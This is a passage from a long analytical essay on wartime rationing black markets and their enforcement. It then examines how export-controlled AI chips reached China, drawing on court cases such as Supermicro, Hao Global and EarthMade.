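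Suppose grocers divert ten of the 40 sacks, while the total supply and enforcement stay the same. Then 40 of the 70 households get no legal sugar, and the ten of them willing to pay the most would typically pay at least $8.25 each. The gain from an illegal sale is now $5.25, so a 4 per cent chance of a $100 penalty no longer deters anyone. Grocers would keep diverting sugar until the illegal price fell to about $7, when they would have diverted about 22 sacks, more than half the supply.

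Other economists expected high illegal prices for different reasons. Martin Bronfenbrenner, also writing in 1947, concluded that the black-market price would usually exceed the price without controls. Plumptre notes that Bronfenbrenner studied a firm with some power over its own price, while Boulding wrote about a competitive market.

Quintas objects to the simplification in Boulding's textbook that black-market demand is the same as ordinary demand if buyers face no legal or moral sanctions. Buyers who get part of what they want at the ceiling price have money left over. A family that buys ten sacks of sugar over a year at $3 each instead of $6 saves $30, and may spend some of that on black-market sugar. The effect is probably small for a cheap good like sugar, but it could matter for rent or fuel.

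### Risk, conscience and organised crime

So far each illegal sack has carried the same risk. Quintas assumes instead that the cost of secrecy and risk rises faster than the quantity sold, because a large illegal business is harder to hide. Suppose the first illegal sack costs a grocer 50 cents in expected punishment, the second adds $1, the third $1.50, and so on. With a gain of $3 a sack, he stops after the sixth. When more legal sugar cuts the gain to $1, he stops after the second. On this assumption, extra legal supply shrinks the black market but does not eliminate it.

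Penalties that ignore quantity deter large illegal sales less than small ones. If the fine is $100 however much a grocer sells, an illegal sale of 50 sacks that brings in an extra $150 leaves him $50 ahead even if he is certain to pay the fine. To deter large dealers, a court must make the penalty grow with the amount they divert, or close their businesses.

Many people also dislike breaking the law, whatever the risk. If a grocer would need $1.50 to overcome his conscience, adding a 2 per cent chance of a $100 penalty brings his total cost to $3.50, which is enough to stop him. Reluctance among buyers works like a fine on them and lowers both the illegal price and the quantity sold. In *Anonymous Money, Moral Sentiments and Welfare*, a theoretical paper on trade that avoids tax, self-esteem and social disapproval determine which consumers buy legally. Social disapproval may be a fragile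 deterrent, though, because shoppers have little of it to fear if their neighbours all buy illegally.

The model also treats illegal dealers as ordinary traders acting separately. This fits many wartime offenders. *Black Markets during World War II* cites Chester Bowles, by then head of the OPA, on violations by previously reputable firms, and describes butchers who made deals under the counter. The gangs that supplied forged petrol coupons fit the model less well. A gang can lower its members' chance of punishment by bribing officials, and if it controls most of the supply, it can also influence the price.

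In Quintas's account of a monopolist, each extra illegal sale lowers the black-market price, while each sack of sugar held back from legal customers raises it. The monopolist therefore has a reason to limit illegal sales, which a small grocer does not. Breaking up a gang that monopolizes the trade might leave a town with more illegal sugar at a lower price, if many small dealers take over.

### When supply is not fixed

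A price ceiling can worsen the shortage it is meant to manage, because a farmer who gets $3 a sack may grow less sugar than one who gets $6. It is less obvious whether the black market increases output, and Quintas finds that this depends on the rules for legal sales.

A delivery quota can protect legal supply even if the black market survives. Without a quota, a producer facing a ceiling price of $3 makes sugar until the last sack costs him $3. A higher black-market price then leads him to move sacks from legal customers to illegal ones rather than make more. But if the government requires him to deliver a fixed quota that is more than he would choose to sell at $3, he has to produce any illegal sacks in addition to it. He will do so if the illegal price covers their cost and the risk.

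Without a quota, diversion can lead to more diversion. Customers who find the shop empty turn to the black market and drive up the price there, which tempts producers to move more sugar out of legal sale. In the sugar example, if ten sacks leave the town, the last of the remaining 30 is worth $7. The gain from an illegal sale then rises to $4, which equals the expected penalty from a 4 per cent chance of losing $100. Quintas expected the process to stop once the authorities would notice any further fall in legal sales. He thought this matched the experience of people who had lived under price controls, but complained that a decade of Spanish records that could have been used to test it had never been released.

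### What go-betweens contribute

Illegal sellers cannot advertise, and Rothbard observes that this makes it harder for consumers to learn about the goods. A household might spend $1 worth of time finding a willing grocer, and the grocer might spend another $1 checking that the household will not report him. With an expected penalty of $2, the total cost is $4, more than the $3 they could gain between them. A go-between who already knows and trusts both sides might replace the search and the check for 50 cents. The total then falls to $2.50, and the sale goes ahead under the same enforcement.

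People can also get rationed goods through their own connections. Bignon (2007), in *Black Markets and Greys Networks for Illegal Exchanges in post WW2 Germany*, used archives to study Germany from May 1945 to June 1948, when rationing worked badly. Prices on what he calls grey markets, which were also illegal, were far lower than on the black market. Dealing there took much more trouble, but Germans used them more often. Black-market prices from such a period may therefore describe the smaller and more expensive part of illegal trade.

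Intermediaries can also bear risk more easily. A grocer who sells one illegal sack has a 98 per cent chance of gaining $3 and a 2 per cent chance of losing $97. He makes $1 on average, but if he is cautious he may not want the gamble. Someone who finances 500 such sales can expect gains of $1,500 and about ten fines of $100 each, leaving a profit of $500. If the risks are independent, his chance of losing money overall is only about 5 per cent. He can therefore promise to pay the grocers' fines in return for a share of their profits. The average cost of punishment stays the same, but the grocers fear it less. The arrangement is safe only while each sale is detected separately, since one informer or one set of accounts could expose all 500 at once.

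### Should people be allowed to sell their rations?

In the lottery, a household that values a sack of sugar at $4 may win the right to buy one for $3, while a household that values it at $9 gets nothing. If the winner can sell its coupon to the other household for $3, both are better off, because the winner gives up a gain of only $1 and the buyer pays $6 in all for a sack it values at $9. Without resale, the 40 winners would typically pay $120 for sugar worth $260 to them. If resale is allowed, the same 40 sacks go to the households that value them most and are worth $320.

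Even the lottery without resale leaves buyers as a group better off than a free price of $6, at which they would get $320 worth of sugar for $240. But this depends on the shape of demand. *Price Controls and Consumer Surplus* shows that a price ceiling can harm consumers overall even when supply is fixed, because the good goes to people who value it less. This can happen when a few buyers need the good very badly and most hardly care, which is also when resale matters most.

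Legal trade in coupons also undercuts illegal sellers. If anyone can buy a coupon for $3, nobody needs to pay a grocer more than $6 for a sack. Under flowback, a grocer who charges $6 without taking a coupon has to spend the extra $3 on a coupon himself, so he gains nothing from the sale unless a thief or forger supplies coupons cheaply.

The poor may benefit most from resale, since they can sell rations they cannot afford to use. *Queues, Rations, and Market* (Sah 1987) ranked four ways of distributing a scarce good by how well the poor fare under each. Rations that people may sell came first, followed by rations they may not sell, queues, and leaving everything to the market.

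Not everyone gains, however, and Sah cites Tobin's *A Survey of the Theory of Rationing* (1952) on this point. People can lose when sales bring otherwise unused coupons into use. If drivers leave 3 per cent of their petrol coupons unspent and the government then allows sales, someone will use nearly all of the spare ones, so the government has to cut every ration by about 3 per cent to keep petrol use the same. A driver who always used exactly his own ration is then worse off.

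Resale can do more harm where people get goods by waiting in line. Gang and Tower (1988), in *The Stahl-Alexeev paradox*, give a simple proof that adding a black market to queues does not necessarily help everyone. When goods can be resold at a profit, more people queue, so those who want the goods only for themselves wait longer. Coupons sent by post avoid this problem.

Rations based on need are a harder case for legal resale. If American drivers could have sold their B and C coupons, every driver would have had a reason to exaggerate their need, even those who didn't want to drive more. A legal market also gives thieves somewhere to sell stolen coupons. Britain's ban on loose coupons avoided this, but it also prevented harmless exchanges between strangers.

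Some economists doubt that saleable coupons are worth the trouble. Schechter (1980), in *Suboptimization by Rationing*, argues against rationing petrol even when drivers can sell spare coupons at the market price. In the sugar example, a tax of $3 a sack has the same effect as saleable coupons if the proceeds are shared among the people who would have received them. Buyers pay $6, sellers keep $3, and nobody has to print, count or guard 40 coupons. But the government would have to set the tax correctly, and if it underestimated demand, the shops would run out. Coupons avoid this problem because the government fixes the quantity and the price adjusts to demand.

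Whether resale is acceptable also depends on why the government controls the good. A government that rations petrol to save fuel need not care which driver burns it. But if it wants to keep a good away from particular buyers, it can allow resale only among people it has already approved, and it has to check every new holder as carefully as the first.

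## How large were the wartime black markets, and what reduced them?

At its worst, the American black market probably took about 5% of civilian petrol and perhaps 20% of the meat. Both figures began as official estimates. The Independent Institute quotes the economic historian Hugh Rockoff's warning that any such estimate has a wide margin of error, because illegal trade leaves poor records.

### Cases, price checks and Clinard's businesses

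The Office of Price Administration (OPA) counted 280,724 sanctions in just over five years, according to its *Twenty-Second Quarterly Report for the Period Ended May 31, 1947* (1947). The figure counts official actions, so a grocer whom the agency both sued for damages and put under an injunction appears twice. It also includes actions against landlords who charged too much rent. *Black Markets during World War II* nevertheless reports it as 280,724 violators. The Independent Institute gives a lower total for the same years, 259,966. The difference of 20,758 equals the number of "district office revocations" in the OPA's table, so the lower total evidently omits that line.

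Case counts also depend on how hard officials look. The OPA's Atlanta and Dallas regions had similar populations, industries and numbers of enforcement staff, but in July 1944 Dallas brought 161 food cases and Atlanta 33. Judged by cases alone, Dallas's black market would have seemed five times as large. According to agency letters cited in Cantrell's *Consuming Victory* (2018), food overcharges the next month stood at 16 per cent in the Dallas region and 13 per cent in Atlanta. The Atlanta figure may have been too low, since it came from the head of food enforcement there, who was defending his lawyers against a complaint that they did too little. Even so, the two regions were probably not far apart.

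Measuring overcharging rates of this kind requires someone to compare shop prices with the legal ceilings. *Ration News*, a column in a Utah newspaper, announced one March that volunteers would visit every food shop in the state and check prices for an undisclosed basket of goods. Such a survey covers honest shops as well as suspected ones, so it shows better than court records how common overcharging was. But a butcher was unlikely to offer a volunteer the steak he kept under the counter, and a list of prices would miss tie-in sales and cuts in quality.

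The estimated size of the black market in meat depends heavily on what is counted. *Black Markets during World War II* cites a Department of Agriculture estimate that 20 per cent of all meat reached the black market, and another figure that 90 per cent of sales by slaughterhouses and wholesalers were above the legal price. Both could be true, since a packer could overcharge for meat that still went to customers with the required ration points.

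The sociologist Marshall Clinard's *The Black Market* (1952) examined manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers who overcharged openly, disguised an overcharge, or failed to keep the records the OPA required. It left out shoppers, thieves and forgers. According to American Heritage, Clinard concluded that between one in five and one in two filling-station operators broke the rules at some point. The country had about 225,000 stations, which implies between 45,000 and 112,000 offenders. The estimate does not measure how much petrol they diverted, since a man who once filled a friend's tank without a coupon counts the same as one who bought forged coupons every week.

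### Where "5 per cent" and "one in fifteen" come from

Accounts of the period often say that Americans bought 5 per cent of their petrol with counterfeit coupons. *Black Markets during World War II* takes this figure from *Facts You Should Know*, a statement the OPA issued in November 1943. American Heritage instead gives 5 per cent as the size of the whole petrol black market at its peak that winter, which would include stolen coupons and sales without any coupon.

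The broader meaning fits the other evidence better. Five per cent of the civilian allocation was about 17.6 million gallons a week. Late in 1944 the OPA was finding forged coupons for 1.5 million gallons a week, so counterfeits alone could have reached that level only if it was missing more than nine forgeries in ten. Coupons stolen from ration boards covered an average of about 550,000 gallons a day over eighteen months, or roughly 1 per cent of the allocation if drivers eventually used them all. Forgery, theft and favours to regular customers could plausibly add up to 5 per cent. The total may have been higher, since *Black Markets during World War II* cites an estimate of 8 per cent from Maxwell and Balcom's *Gasoline Rationing in the United States, II* (1946).

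Another estimate, quoted by Newsweek in the spring of 1944, cannot be right. Chester Bowles, then head of the OPA, put dealings in illegal petrol coupons at $1 billion a month, but the entire civilian allocation was about 1.5 billion gallons a month, worth some $300 million at the usual price of around 20 cents a gallon. Perhaps he meant $1 billion a year, or black markets of every kind.

The claim that one business in fifteen was charged with illicit dealing goes back at least to Richard Lingeman's popular history *Don't You Know There's a War On?* (1970). The Independent Institute and *Black Markets during World War II* both took it from him, and neither gives his source. The claim is believable if "charged" covers every kind of official action. The OPA's chief investigator in Massachusetts, Patrick Carr, spoke in 1943 of more than two million wholesalers and retailers, and a fifteenth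 of two million is about 133,000, or half the number of sanctions. But the OPA started only about 19,000 criminal cases, which would be fewer than one business in a hundred even if every defendant had been a different business.

### A ton of meat in a month

Questioning the public can uncover purchases that no inspector saw. According to EBSCO's *Black market in the 1940s*, the New York Times estimated in 1944 that 70 per cent of New York City's residents had used the black market and that about a third of those, or just under a quarter of all residents, did so regularly. Such polls and estimates do not measure the volume of goods traded, and people disagreed about what counted as using the black market. A woman who borrowed her sister's coupons had broken the rules but might honestly have said that she had never used it.

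The reporter Ray Sprigle went undercover as a meat buyer in Pittsburgh for the Post-Gazette in March and April 1945 and obtained more than a ton of black-market meat within a month, according to War History Online's *Meat is Such a Treat*. A ton would have lasted one person about fifteen years at two and a half pounds a week, the most that an earlier government campaign had asked adults to eat. The Post-Gazette ran his seven-part series on its front page, and 22 other newspapers also published it. A grand jury indicted some of the dealers, and the OPA revised its meat programme.

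Sprigle proved that a stranger with money could buy illegal meat in bulk, which a count of past cases could not have shown. His purchases are weak evidence of how much of the country's meat was sold illegally. He chose a city with a notorious black market, and a persistent buyer can find a ton of meat whether dealers sell ten tons a month or ten thousand.

In 1943 a Collier's writer named Miller ran a similar test with petrol. He drove from Brownsville, Texas, to the Canadian border without giving up any coupons. Some stations refused him, but Automobile and American Life reports that many sold to him at the normal price. A survey of petrol prices would have missed these sales. The station owners also made no illegal profit from them, unless they had surplus petrol that they could not otherwise sell.

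### Why meat leaked more than petrol

Rockoff found that quality fell even in fuel oil, coal and petrol, and took this as a sign that evasion was everywhere. Some dealers, for example, stretched petrol with a substance called Lubrigas. Selling a worse grade at the price of a better one is harder with petrol than with meat, because ordinary petrol is fairly uniform while meat varies by animal and cut.

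If uniformity gave so little protection, the larger difference between meat and petrol was probably that meat could bypass the controlled channel, while nearly all petrol passed through refineries and large wholesalers. A woman whose husband bought cattle for a small packing firm later recalled that the rules let him buy one cow at a time, but the ranchers would not sell him fewer than three. He bought all three, and two went to the black market.

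The estimates of 5 to 8 per cent for petrol and 20 per cent for meat fit this explanation but are too rough to prove it. People also wanted meat every day, and selling it illegally may have been more profitable than selling petrol.

### Making petrol coupons traceable

The Federal Register's *Mileage Rationing; Gasoline Regulations* (1943) introduced an identification folder that linked the OPA's numbered petrol coupons to a named person and vehicle. The numbers appeared on all B and C coupons from March 1944. Drivers also had to write the car's registration number on their coupons, so that an inspector could trace a suspicious coupon to a car.

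Endorsement depended on the public's cooperation. The Office of Price Administration promoted it to schools and colleges with a leaflet, *Gasoline. Endorse all your gasoline coupons now! help eliminate black marketing* (1944), and the oil industry paid for $500,000 of newspaper advertisements against the black market. *Ration News* reported that the first four days of a statewide check in Utah found more than 80 per cent of motorists complying. That was a good response to a tedious request, but if perhaps one honest driver in six or seven forgot to sign, a blank coupon in a dealer's bundle was only weak evidence of black-market sales. A dishonest dealer could also fill in a made-up number.

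Numbering also left a gap because it began with the B and C coupons, and some forgeries, such as the Purple Gang's, were A coupons. To deal with stolen coupons, the OPA cancelled old issues from time to time, as Maxwell and Balcom discuss. A thief with several years' supply then had to sell it quickly, before it became worthless.

Checks on deposited coupons brought the clearest results. When a verification centre traced a bad coupon to a station, the OPA could fine the dealer, deduct the missing gallons from his next delivery or close him down. This penalised the person best able to tell that something was wrong, since a dealer who buys coupons in bulk knows they did not come from his customers. American Heritage says the crackdown took effect in the winter of 1944–45, a year after the black market's peak.

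Civilians' excess petrol use halved between the autumn of 1944 and the following spring. This offers some support, but the boards' review of B and C rations may also have contributed, and nobody can now separate the two effects. The excess peaked half a year after numbering began, so serial numbers alone did not solve the problem.

Food stamps were harder to police in this way. In Georgia, a bottling company sold used sugar stamps to a feed and flour merchant, who deposited them as if they were new and drew on his account to buy sugar in lots of 30,000 to 60,000 pounds. Cantrell also describes an official in the Atlanta region who watched dealers overdraw their ration accounts for sugar in 1944. The same records showed a far larger overdraft for meat. The official had little faith in reporting offenders to the enforcement lawyers, who were too busy or sent a letter that the dealer ignored.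 The accounts showed which dealers had a shortfall, as designed, but hardly anyone was available to pursue them.

### Suspensions, damages and prison

At different times the OPA had between 2,000 and 5,000 investigators and between 500 and 1,000 lawyers, in addition to its volunteers. Carr counted fewer than 3,000 investigators in late 1943, or about one for every 700 wholesalers and retailers. At one business per working day, an investigator would have needed more than two years to visit all 700, and an ordinary inquiry took longer than a day. Staffing was also uneven. The Atlanta region's offices had about five lawyers each at the end of 1945, and the region lost 16 investigators between November and December of that year.

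The table shows the OPA's record for its main court and administrative actions. These actions cover price, rent and rationing offences together, and some were still open when the agency closed.

| Action | Started | Won | Lost | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders suspending a dealer from rationed goods | 52,297 | 41,784 | 4,748 | 5,864 |
| Injunction suits | 78,081 | 48,899 | 1,606 | 16,389 |
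| Triple-damages suits on consumers' behalf | 26,094 | 13,860 | 605 | 4,896 |
| Triple-damages suits on the government's own account | 12,638 | 6,303 | 334 | 1,900 |
| Licence suspension suits | 1,013 | 328 | 66 | 442 |
| Federal criminal cases | 13,999 | 11,600 | 315 | 1,500 |
| Local criminal cases | 5,127 | 4,553 | 216 | 392 |

The OPA rarely lost in court, but an agency that can pursue only a small part of the offences it suspects will choose the ones it can prove. Its success rate is therefore a very poor measure of a shopkeeper's chance of getting caught.

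Suspension hurt a dealer most directly, because a filling station has little to sell besides petrol. Automobile and American Life reports that more than 4,000 stations lost their selling licences. Most of these must have been suspension orders, which the agency issued through its own hearings, since it won only 328 licence suits against businesses of every kind. If Clinard's range is right, between one in 11 and one in 28 of the stations that broke the rules closed as a result. That risk was probably not much of a threat to a dealer who sold a few gallons to friends. It may have mattered more to one who relied on forged coupons, because each deposit gave the verification centre another chance to find him.

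Triple damages were meant to get customers to help enforce price controls. Under the 1942 law, an overcharged consumer could sue for $50 or three times the overcharge, whichever was greater, plus legal costs (quoted in *Gilbert v. Thierry*, U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 1945). Someone who had paid ten cents too much for butter could claim 500 times the loss. In practice the incentive was weaker, because customers who wanted to keep buying from a grocer had good reason not to sue. When the OPA settled such claims itself, it sent the money to the Treasury about seven times as often as to the customer.

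All these proceedings brought the government $73 million, an average of about $260 per sanction. That total would have been higher if the OPA had resolved all its cases; it passed some 6,000, with claims of more than $50 million, to the Department of Justice. By comparison, the New York Times put the black market in food alone at $1.2 billion a year. A business that expected to pay a few hundred dollars, perhaps years later, could treat the penalty as an ordinary expense.

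The maximum criminal sentence was a year in prison and a $5,000 fine. Of the 11,600 people and firms convicted in federal court, 5,312 were only fined and 3,318 received probation or a suspended sentence. Just under 3,000 went to prison, about one prison sentence for every 95 sanctions of all kinds. In the Atlanta region, prosecutors mostly reserved criminal charges for organised trade. Forty of the Birmingham office's 44 criminal cases involved rings that dealt in stolen or counterfeit coupons.

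Shoppers faced little risk of punishment. Cantrell argues that the OPA's reluctance to punish housewives made small illegal purchases seem acceptable. Drivers faced a slightly greater risk, but only 32,500 of them lost their coupons, in a country that had almost 30 million cars when rationing began.

None of these measures ended the black market in meat. Meat rationing stopped in November 1945, after which nobody needed forged points or a dishonest local board, but the black market continued because sellers could still get more than the legal price. It lasted until President Truman lifted the price ceilings on meat in October 1946.

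### Did people obey because the rules were fair?

Critics of controls think the persistence of the black market in meat was predictable. In an account published by the Independent Institute, the economist Robert Higgs explains that the government held prices down while wartime wages rose. Customers then had money they could not spend legally, and sellers had a strong incentive to take it. Higgs quotes Rockoff's conclusion that a modern state can hold prices down in such conditions, but only through "a drastic regimentation of economic life". On this view, low prices make black markets inevitable, and appeals to patriotism only slow their growth.

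Many people obeyed the rationing rules despite the incentive to cheat. American drivers used about 40 per cent less petrol in 1943 and 1944 than before the war, even though inspectors were few and coupons were easy to find. Bowles thought that 2 to 5 per cent of the population was dishonest by nature, that 20 per cent would obey any rule, and that the remaining 75 per cent or so wanted to be honest but did not want to be the only ones. These figures were his impression after three years in the job and were not based on a survey. If he was roughly right, compliance could collapse quickly once people believed that their neighbours were cheating. Some motorists reasoned that if the black market had so much petrol, there could not be a real shortage. Advertisements about the size of the "black gasoline" problem may have strengthened that belief as well as warning people off.

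Clinard also doubted that profit was the whole explanation, since businesses in the same trade and under the same pressure behaved differently. He gave more weight to what their owners thought of the regulations and whether other businessmen looked down on violators. Many businessmen apparently did not consider overcharging a crime.

American Heritage finds that most drivers complied when rationing followed real need, and that the black market flourished when the rules seemed petty, as with the 1943 ban on pleasure driving in the East. The New York Automobile Club accused the inspectors who enforced it of "Gestapo methods". But the ban is not clear evidence that petty rules drove the black market, because in June 1943, while it was in force, the government also cut the basic ration in the East to three gallons a week. Drivers therefore had a greater need for illegal petrol as well as a new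 grievance, and either could have sent them to the black market.

The offences people admitted to without embarrassment are better evidence that they had their own idea of fairness. Farmers in an Ohio town pooled their petrol coupons so the school team could travel to its games. A minister's congregation gave him spare coupons to keep him preaching, and his daughter used some to run a car pool. Transferring rations was illegal, but these people were sharing what the government had already allowed them. Low prices alone would not lead anyone to give coupons away.

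### Britain, occupied France and defeated Germany

Mark Roodhouse makes a similar argument in *Black Market Britain*. Britons who bought a little extra under the counter often still believed in "fair shares", and used that idea to excuse small offences and condemn large ones. This allowed many petty offences but limited how far most of them went. It also helped that the British were rarely hungry. Bread and potatoes were not rationed during the war, so a family that kept to the rules could fill up on them.

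Occupied France had neither advantage. Much of the country's food went to Germany, and refusing to deliver crops could seem patriotic. Until 1943, German purchasing agencies also bought heavily on the French black market. The official ration for an adult in a large city gave roughly 1,200 to 1,300 calories a day, perhaps half of what a person needs. Even the Vichy government, which collaborated with the occupiers, accepted that some illegal buying was unavoidable. Its March 1942 law against the black market spared people who bought only for their family's needs from the heavier penalties.

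Bignon found that people in defeated Germany relied on networks of acquaintances. In the British zone, official rations fell to about 1,000 calories a day in the spring of 1946. On New Year's Eve that year, the Archbishop of Cologne, Cardinal Frings, told his congregation that people in need could take what was necessary to preserve their life and health if they had no other way to get it. Germans soon called this *fringsen*. In June 1948 the western zones introduced a new currency and freed many prices, and goods that traders had been holding back appeared in shop windows within days.

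These comparisons cannot separate the effect of consent from that of supply, because the French and Germans had less food as well as less reason to respect the authorities. They do suggest that people keep believing in fair shares only if the legal share is enough to live on, as it was in Britain, where no one was asked to manage on 1,000 calories a day.

### Sweets off the ration, twice

Britain provides a cleaner test of the effect of supply because it ended the rationing of sweets twice, only four years apart and under the same legal system. The government first took sweets and chocolate off the ration in April 1949. People who had been limited to a few ounces a week since 1942 bought far more than the factories could replace. Sugar was still scarce, and Britain was short of dollars to import more. Shops ran out, queues formed, and the government resumed rationing in August.

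When the government tried again in February 1953, supply was better, and the Ministry of Food gave manufacturers extra sugar to meet the first rush. Customers queued again, but this time the shops could restock and rationing did not return. In the sugar example, this is as if supply had grown from 40 sacks to the 70 that households wanted at the legal price. A coupon is then worth nothing, so nobody has a reason to steal or forge one. This worked even though household sugar stayed rationed until that September.

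## How do restricted AI chips reach China, and how many have arrived?

An American filling station in 1943 had to hand coupons back to its supplier to restock, but the seller of an AI chip gets no such record back. The seller gets money and a form naming the final user, and unless somebody inspects the chip's stated location, that form may be the only evidence of where it went. The public therefore knows about chip smuggling mainly from criminal cases and from journalists who found the sellers, and every estimate of its scale depends on a guess about how much smuggling these sources have missed.

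### From the server maker to the end user

Nvidia designs the chips, and companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo build them into servers, often with eight chips in each. Diverting a server usually takes a nominal buyer, a company in a permitted country that orders the server and claims it is for itself or another acceptable customer. The server then goes to a transit country, often Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and a broker sends it on to the end user in China. Payment travels the other way, usually through companies in several countries, so the server maker may never see a Chinese name.

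A company can serve as the nominal buyer with little more than a name. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, was a front for sending chips to China, including 400 A100s, and that it never took part in a property deal. In another case, the department alleges that a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023. The order included 600 servers with a chip that needed an export licence.

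The transit country matters because a server bound for China needs a licence, while one bound for Malaysia often did not. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes shipments that left Los Angeles with paperwork that appeared valid, because their stated destinations, Malaysia and Singapore, required no licence at the time. EconoTimes reports that the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for both countries and three others in November 2026, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

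### Admissions and allegations

Three recent American cases each involve at least $160 million worth of chips or servers. A guilty plea settles what that defendant did but does not bind anyone else charged in the case, so the table separates admissions from allegations.

| Case | Admitted in a guilty plea | Alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | A contractor, Willy Sun, conspired to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice | A co-founder and a manager in Taiwan directed the scheme, and most of $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China |
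| Hao Global | Alan Hsu and his company exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of chips | Two other men helped to disguise, inspect or recover chips bound for China |
| EarthMade | Nothing | The company's owner, Greg Lui, smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China |

### The Supermicro case

Prosecutors say that in the Supermicro case people inside the seller deceived their own colleagues, whereas in most diversion schemes the buyer deceives the seller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, which names Sun, Wally Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board, and Steven Chang of its Taiwan office. It alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives of a South-East Asian company, "Company-1", what to order. The servers went from the United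 States to Supermicro's premises in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed Company-1's large purchases, held up shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, and that Chang found a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. EconoTimes reports that in August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in Company-1's possession. Prosecutors say that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China.

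The replicas made the count appear correct, much as forged coupons did for a wartime petrol dealer. They appeared again that December, when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

The $2.5 billion that news reports usually give as the size of the scheme is what Company-1 spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that "most" of Company-1's orders ended up in China but doesn't give a total. It gives a value only for the servers that went there between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. The alleged diversion could therefore be anything from just over half of the $2.5 billion to nearly all of it.

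Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Because he will not be sentenced until September 2027, he has a reason to help them, but the camera footage supports at least his account of the replicas. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang has not appeared. Supermicro is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that the accused men deceived the company. In August the company added that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

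### Hao Global and the ransom

Alan Hsu's Texas company, Hao Global, had been inactive for ten years when he began buying Nvidia chips in October 2024. Drawing on court papers, The Wire China reports that his first purchase was 60 circuit boards from Lenovo for $10.8 million. Each board held eight H100s, which makes 480 chips at $22,500 each. Hsu told Lenovo that the boards were for an American user, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, and the boards reached Hong Kong through New York and Singapore without trouble.

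His second order was larger, 300 boards for $55.6 million, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. The real customer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. Agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped the first instalment in Atlanta in February 2025. Hsu then turned to a network of warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that workers there, directed by Fanyue Gong, covered Nvidia's name with the name of a fictitious company.

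In May someone told the authorities about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent and then quietly removed the chips. The smugglers assumed thieves had taken them, and a person connected to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return. A team allegedly organised by Benlin Yuan came to check the chips, and the money then arrived in a government-controlled account. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

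Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the chips they "exported and attempted to export" at $160 million or more. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* puts the number at more than 7,000, and the local news site Covering Katy reports that Hsu paid for $53 million worth. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling, counts 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China, about a quarter of CyberScoop's figure.

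Lenovo told The Wire China that Hsu had falsified his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether the company should have checked its customer more carefully. Lenovo sold $10.8 million of equipment to a firm that, according to Covering Katy, operated from an empty office with a fake address.

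### The $300 million case

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer in California. The U.S. Department of Justice announced charges of conspiracy and smuggling in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The alleged exports went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Lui is a different kind of nominal buyer from Hsu because his company already sold servers, so a large order from it would have looked normal.

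The indictment described in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) alleges that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shippers are usually paid to move servers and don't buy them, so payments of this size suggest that the companies were fronting for somebody else. The indictment also alleges that a co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that 27 servers sent to Kuala Lumpur, for which Lui had paid about $7.6 million, had gone on to a buyer in China.

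Those 27 servers cost about $280,000 each. If the rest cost the same and each held eight chips, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is suspected of diverting chips, but no court has tested the allegation. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's list of the servers at Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. Epoch AI quotes both figures and treats the difference, 50,000 chips, as possibly diverted.

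The gap in Megaspeed's inventory, like the wartime petrol dealer's shortage of ten coupons, could have an innocent cause. Some of the chips might have been in storage or in transit, Megaspeed might have sold them lawfully to another company in the region, or the list might have been incomplete. To allow for these possibilities, Epoch AI assumes that between zero and 50,000 chips went to China.

In September 2026 C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined who owns Megaspeed and found a complicated set of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. This is further reason to investigate the company, but a Chinese-owned company in Singapore can still keep its chips in Malaysia rather than send them to China.

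### What C4ADS found in public records

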